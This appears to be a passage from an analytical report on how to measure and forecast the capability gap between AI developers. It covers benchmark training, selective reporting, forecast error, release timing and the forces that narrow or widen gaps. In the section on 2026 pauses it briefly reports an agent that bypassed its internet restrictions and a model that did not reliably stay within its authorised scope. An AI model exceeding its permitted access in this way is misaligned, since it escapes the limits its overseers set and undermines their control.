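Developers may also train on tasks that resemble a known test without using its answers. Kaliaperumal describes a possible case at Anthropic. Claude Opus 5 scored almost four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, but it was statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and the open model Kimi K3 on Witness, an independent puzzle test that developers could not train on. A developer with few resources might rely more on such training, which would widen its gap on private tests.

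Harder content is the best-supported explanation for at least part of the change in the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 but trailed by 29 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, and secrecy can't explain the difference because both tests appear to be public. The science tasks may require knowledge and persistence that Kimi lacks. But Terminal-Bench-Science is also very new, and developers have had little time to train for it, so these results can't fully separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of training towards known tests.

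In a better experiment, testers would randomly split a large set of new tasks, publish one half, keep the other private, and test every developer's next models on both. If two developers were ten points apart on the private half and six on the public half, publication would have narrowed the gap by four points, apart from sampling error. Scale AI used a similar design when it compared public and private commercial tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 moved ahead of GPT-5 on the private ones. But the two groups of tasks came from different kinds of software, so differences in difficulty may again have affected the result.

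### Selective reporting

Developers choose which scores to announce, and publishing only the favourable ones can mislead readers even if every score was measured honestly. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and the difference between their scores on each benchmark has an independent margin of error of five points. If one developer publishes only its five best comparisons, its model will appear to lead by three points on average.

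*Understanding AI Benchmarks* lists less obvious measurement choices that can affect a benchmark gap. A developer may count the best of several attempts when its competitor counted only one, or remove tasks it considers unfair. It may have several agents work in parallel and submit the answer they agree on. It may also compare its new model's score with a rival's score from months earlier, even though the benchmark's maintainers have since fixed errors in the tasks.

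The choice of benchmarks limits independent comparisons too. Kaliaperumal compared six models on the fourteen benchmarks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launch table that had results for all six. GPT-5.6 Sol came first, averaging 97.6% of the top score on each benchmark. But OpenAI chose the benchmarks in the table, and Sol might not come first on a list chosen by Anthropic.

Laboratories can also be selective about which benchmarks they drop. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro in the same month that its launch table showed GPT-5.6 Sol 15.4 points behind Claude Fable 5 on it. Its reasons were sound, since five engineers had reviewed each suspect task and Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark independently. A forecaster should still check how a model does on the tests its developer has stopped reporting.

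### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison of two developers' models needs the same:

- benchmark version and tasks, with faulty tasks removed before anyone knows how the models did on them;
- harness, or an equal effort to find the best harness for each model;
- cost limit per task, since effort settings with the same name can use very different amounts of computation;
- memory, processing power and time limits;
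- access to the web and to project histories;
- number of attempts, with several full runs to reduce noise;
- grader and scoring rules.

The testers should also publish the result for each task, which lets readers calculate the narrower margin for models that took the same test.

The choice of harness is the hardest of these to settle. A shared harness may suit one developer's models better, while results from separate harnesses may reflect how much work the testers put into each. Testers can run the comparison both ways and see whether the same model wins. In the Center for AI Safety's runs, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by just two points when only GPT-5.4 had its developer's harness. That result makes OpenAI's reported 4.3-point lead doubtful, but it doesn't establish that Opus was better.

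## Can a gap between developers be extrapolated?

A forecaster who knows today's gap between two developers, and how fast each is improving, can extend both trend lines and subtract one from the other. The result is much less certain than either trend line, because the gap is a small difference between two large numbers and the errors in both affect it.

### The error in a forecast gap

Let G be today's gap, and let the leader and the follower gain b_L and b_F points a year. The forecast for h years ahead is

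gap = G + (b_L − b_F) × h

If errors in today's gap are unrelated to errors in the rates, the variance of the forecast (its standard error squared) is

s_G² + h² × (s_L² + s_F² − 2ρ × s_L × s_F)

Here s_G is the standard error of today's gap, s_L and s_F are the standard errors of the two rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two rates.

Suppose a leader is 8 points ahead and gains 15 points a year, while a follower gains 17, and each rate has a standard error of 2 points. After a year the gap should be 6 points. If the errors in the two rates are uncorrelated and the starting gap is known exactly, the standard error of the forecast gap is √(4 + 4), or 2.8 points, and the 95% range runs from about 0.5 to 11.5. The forecast of the leader's progress is quite informative, at 15 points give or take 4. But the gap is expected to narrow by only 2 points, with a margin of 5.5,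 and there is about a one in four chance that it will widen.

If the errors in the two forecasts were positively correlated, they would partly cancel out, and with ρ at 0.5 the range would narrow to between 2.1 and 9.9 points. The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 show no sign of a positive correlation between OpenAI and Anthropic, though one seems plausible because developers buy similar chips and read the same papers. Over the five half-years from January 2024 to July 2026, OpenAI tended to gain most when Anthropic gained least (a correlation of −0.66). Five observations are compatible with any correlation from almost −1 to about 0.5, but forecasters can't count on errors cancelling.

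The starting gap is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Opus 5 runs from 158.9 to 164.7, which implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. If both developers' scores had independent errors of that size, the range in the example would widen to between −1.4 and 13.4. It would then no longer be clear from the forecast which developer would be ahead.

Gaps also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. GPT-5.5 Pro leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.7 points in the May 2026 table and by 7.1 points in the September table. A forecaster could easily mistake this revision for a trend.

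### Percentages near the ceiling

On a single benchmark, a gap in percentage points changes even if the difference in ability stays the same. The table assumes that one model is always one logit (one unit of log-odds) better than another.

| Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 |

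As both models improve, the gap first triples and then almost disappears. A forecaster who saw only the widening or only the narrowing would wrongly conclude that the leader was pulling away or that the follower was catching up.

The measured gap between two models can depend heavily on the benchmark, as three generations of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests show. According to scores reproduced by Zvi, GPT-6.2 Astra beat the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol by 1 point on the oldest test (98.5% to 97.5%), 10 points on the second (95.8% to 85.8%) and about 15 points on the third with the standard harness (70.3% to 54.9%).

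Converting percentages to log-odds removes the compression of gaps near 100%, but it magnifies noise there, so one lucky answer can look like a large lead. On a test with 100 tasks, going from 98 to 99 correct answers adds 0.7 logits, while going from 50 to 51 adds 0.04.

An index that combines easy and hard benchmarks mostly avoids this problem. Epoch AI intends a 10-point jump on its index, the ECI, to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though that depends on the formula, as with any such index. A gap in task length has the opposite problem, because it can grow even when neither developer gains on the other. If five ECI points double the time horizon, as a rule of thumb suggests, a constant eight-point gap would keep the leader's horizon at about three times the follower's. If the follower's horizon then grew from 10 hours to 40, the gap would grow from 20 hours to 80.

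### Leads that jump at each release

The next table shows OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in the first half of 2026, using Epoch AI's September scores and each company's best model so far, including OpenAI's Pro versions.

| Date | New models | OpenAI's lead, ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | none | 5.1 |
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.6 |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.6 |
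| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5.8 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | −0.8 |

A line drawn from 5 February to 23 April shows OpenAI's lead over Anthropic growing by 22 points a year, while a line from 4 February to 9 June shows it shrinking by 17 points a year. The first period falls within the second, and the trends differ because of which company had released a model most recently when each period ended.

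Gaps on coding benchmarks jump just as much. According to figures in Hindustan Times, Anthropic went from 9.2 points behind GPT-6 Astra on FrontierSWE v2 to 4.4 points ahead when it launched Claude Fable 5.2. Rankings can change even more abruptly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its Intelligence Index at the start of September, Google ranked seventh among developers, behind Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai as well as the two leaders. Eleven weeks and several Gemini 4 releases later, it was third and within four points of first place, although the index had changed in the meantime.

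Averaging the gap over every day of a period gives a steadier figure. OpenAI's average lead over Anthropic was 4.1 points in the second half of 2025 and 3.4 in the first half of 2026, so it hardly changed despite the jumps in the table.

Epoch AI's study of acceleration uses another remedy. It draws a straight line between each record-setting model and the next, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. This doesn't work for the latest gap, because nobody yet knows where the line to the next model should go.

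A difference in release frequency can create a gap by itself. Suppose two developers are equally good and both improve steadily by 15 points a year, but one releases its best model every two months and the other every six. On average, the first developer's public model is one month old and the second's is three months old, so the gap between their public models averages 2.5 points.

### Pauses and restricted releases in 2026

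OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026 for safety reasons. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

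At 14 points a year, a two-week pause sets a developer back about half a point, which is too little to see in public scores. A cancelled release has a larger effect because it removes a whole step from those scores. OpenAI's strongest public model stayed the same from early September until GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November. Over three weeks around that launch, OpenAI went from one point behind Anthropic on the Intelligence Index to eight points behind, then back to three. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October, the eight-point gap would probably have been smaller, even though OpenAI's researchers would have known the same amount.

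No trend line could have predicted these decisions. They also affect the public and private gaps differently, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour but presumably kept what it learned from training it.

The gap between developers depends on which models a user can access, because some are restricted. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, 6.5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, while Fable 5.2, which uses the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, is on general sale. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI similarly limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

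A model can also become unavailable after its release. Claude Fable 5 took first place on the ECI in June, a point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic then suspended access after a US government directive, according to ProPakistani. During the suspension, a question about the best model ever released had a different answer from one about the best model available that day.

### A backtest of gap forecasts

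Epoch AI's September table has enough data for a simple backtest. It compares OpenAI's best model with Anthropic's, Google's and the best from any Chinese developer. On the first day of each quarter from January 2025 to January 2026, four rules forecast each gap six months ahead:

- the gap stays as it is;
- it returns to its average over the past year, taken from five quarterly readings;
- it keeps changing at the rate of the past twelve months;
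- it keeps changing at the rate of the past six months.

The table gives each rule's average error in ECI points.

| OpenAI compared with | Stays as it is | Past year's average | Twelve-month trend | Six-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Google | 3.5 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| Best Chinese model | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| All 15 forecasts | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

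Extending the trend made the forecasts worse for every pair of developers. The six-month trend did worst because it mostly extrapolated the timing of releases. On 1 January 2025, for example, OpenAI had just released o1 and led Anthropic by 8.4 points, after trailing by 1.2 points six months earlier. Extending that change gave a forecast lead of 18 points for July, but the actual lead was 4.5.

Leaving the gap unchanged beat the twelve-month trend less clearly, in only nine of the 15 forecasts. Much of the trend's larger average error comes from one forecast for Google. The average gap over the past year did better than either, probably because averaging smooths out some of the effect of release dates.

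These results come from little data. The forecast periods overlap, all three comparisons use the same OpenAI scores, and the table contains revised scores that nobody had at the time. A forecaster in 2025 would also not have known which of the four rules would do best. The case against the six-month trend is fairly strong, but the advantage of the average over the current gap could easily be luck.

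Rules like these work well as long as nothing unusual happens, but all four also missed Anthropic's move into first place. Their January 2026 forecasts put OpenAI between 3.5 and 5.7 points ahead of Anthropic in July, when Anthropic actually led by 0.8 points.

The rule that a gap "stays as it is" has a typical error (root mean square) of 3.7 ECI points. If future errors are similar and normally distributed, a developer that leads by three points today has about a one in five chance of being behind its rival in six months.

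### Forecasting which company will lead

Prediction markets usually have people forecast which company will be first on a given date, as Good Judgment Open does for Humanity's Last Exam. A market's accuracy on such questions is hard to judge without a baseline, since traders can do well by backing the current leader.

In the September ECI table, nine of the 17 changes of leading model that The Decoder counts since February 2024 put a different company in first place. From January 2024 to August 2026, the company that led on the first of a month still led a month later in 22 of 31 cases (71%). It was in first place three months later in 16 of 29 cases (55%).

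Someone who always gave the current leader a 71% chance of still leading a month later would have had a Brier score of about 0.21. At three months, always giving the leader 55% would have scored about 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. A market has to score lower than this to show skill at forecasting the leader.

The baseline depends on OpenAI's dominance of this index. Always naming OpenAI would also have been right 22 times out of 31 at one month and 21 times out of 29 at three months. In hindsight, that was the better rule at three months, but a forecaster in early 2024, when GPT-4 had just lost a year-long lead to Claude 3 Opus, had less reason to choose it. A market that uses another leaderboard needs its own baseline, because the lead may change more or less often there.

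Traders have an advantage over these rules in short-term forecasts because they can follow rumours and announcements of releases. A credible report that a company will launch a model next week is better evidence of who will lead next month than the average gap is. No such reports exist for a date a year away.

### Was Anthropic catching up or pulling ahead?

In the eighteen months to 1 July 2026, Anthropic gained 18.8 ECI points a year and OpenAI gained 12.7. Extending both rates would put Anthropic almost seven points ahead by July 2027. That forecast assumes Anthropic has some lasting advantage, such as better methods or more effective use of AI in its research.

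Naam instead interprets the public record as showing that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. A follower can gain quickly by doing what others have already shown to be possible, but it has to slow down once it has nothing left to copy. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* applies the same reasoning to revenue and suggests that Anthropic's growth may fall back to the industry's rate now that the company has caught up with OpenAI.

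The difference between the two rates depends heavily on when the measurement starts. If it starts on 1 April 2025 instead of 1 January, Anthropic's rate is 16.5 points a year and OpenAI's is 15.2. The later start leaves out the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which brought Anthropic from more than eight points behind OpenAI to less than one point behind. Most of Anthropic's apparent advantage since January therefore comes from that one release.

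The end date matters as much. From October 2025 to July 2026, Anthropic gained 20.7 points a year, up from 16.9 in the previous twelve months. OpenAI's rate rose from 13.4 to 15.6, so both companies sped up by about a fifth. But if the period ends on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's rate is 15.8, slower than in the previous twelve months.

Earlier challengers give some indication of what happens after a follower catches up. Anthropic passed OpenAI in June 2024, and Google passed it in March and again in November 2025. OpenAI retook the lead within three months each time. The clearest case is xAI, which gained 16 points in the seven months between Grok 2 and Grok 4, a rate of 28 points a year. Grok 4 came within a point of OpenAI's best model in July 2025. Over the next seven months xAI gained only five points, and by July 2026 it was almost ten points behind. A forecaster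 who extended xAI's trend in 2025 would have predicted that it would be far ahead.

Results since June also fit the catch-up reading. If Anthropic had kept gaining six points a year on OpenAI, it would have led by about 3.6 ECI points in late November. Zvi reports that Epoch AI instead scores GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the two scores, so this isn't a decisive test.

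The best evidence for a lasting advantage is METR's finding that AI-assisted research had sped up progress inside Anthropic, because the data included unreleased models. If those models are well ahead of OpenAI's, public scores will eventually show it. But METR studied only Anthropic, so its assessment can't establish that the company is speeding up more than its rivals. The public record supports giving Anthropic's faster rate much less weight in a forecast than its size suggests.

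### What narrows gaps

When one company shows that a method works, others can reproduce it. OpenAI released o1-preview, which has an ECI of 135.8, in September 2024 and explained little about how it had trained the model. Just over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.7. The gap between the best Chinese model and OpenAI shrank from 9.6 points to 3.0 in less than four weeks. DeepSeek then published its method, which left other developers with less to work out.

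Followers also need less computing power than the first company did to reach the same level. In its May table, Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later and, if both estimates are right, used about an eleventh of the compute.

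Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is one way to save that much. DeepSeek's paper on R1 (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning on the same base model with 32 billion parameters. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 47.0%. The teacher was DeepSeek's own model, so the comparison shows how powerful the technique is rather than how much any company has taken from a competitor. Distillation requires access to a stronger model, so it is better for closing a gap than for taking the lead.

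Staff who change employers take knowledge with them. In mid-2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals, and made Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, chief scientist of its new laboratory. Meta's best model was 9.6 points behind OpenAI's in early April 2025 and 6.0 points behind a year later, when Meta released Muse Spark. Meta was also spending heavily on data centres, so the new staff may explain only part of the narrowing.

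### What widens gaps

Computing budgets are the best-documented force in the other direction. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, allowing for release date and each developer's efficiency. At the frontier, higher training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Below the frontier, shared progress and companies' own techniques mattered much more, which fits the example of Kimi K2.5. The frontier result is in some tension with *One Capability or Many?*, which found that compute adds little after accounting for release date. Both analyses use incomplete figures for closed models.

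A bigger budget need not make a gap grow. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, the part of the gap that comes from compute is

k × log₁₀(C_L / C_F)

where C_L and C_F are the leader's and the follower's training compute and k is the number of points gained from ten times as much compute. If both companies quadruple their compute every year, the ratio stays the same and so does the gap. If the leader increases its compute fivefold and the follower fourfold, the ratio grows by a quarter. With k at 10, chosen only for illustration, that adds about one point a year, less than the error in a single score. To forecast a widening gap, a forecaster needs evidence that one company's compute is growing faster, and a larger total is not enough.

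AI-assisted research could widen gaps faster, because a company with a better model can use it to build the next one. If scores rise 14 points a year, a leader whose research runs 10% faster than its rival's gains an extra 1.4 points a year. But OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily too, and a speed-up that both companies share raises both scores without changing the gap much. The advantage would have to come from a model that rivals can't use, but most frontier models go on sale within months, and competitors may then be able to use them.

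Unreleased models are the exception, because the gap between them could widen while public scores stay close together. This could happen if safety concerns or government orders keep the best models inside their developers for longer, since rivals could neither use them nor learn from their outputs. Public scores could also exaggerate the gap, because a company that holds back its best model looks weaker than it is. METR had access to Anthropic, but measuring the private gap would require similar access to OpenAI and Google at the same time.
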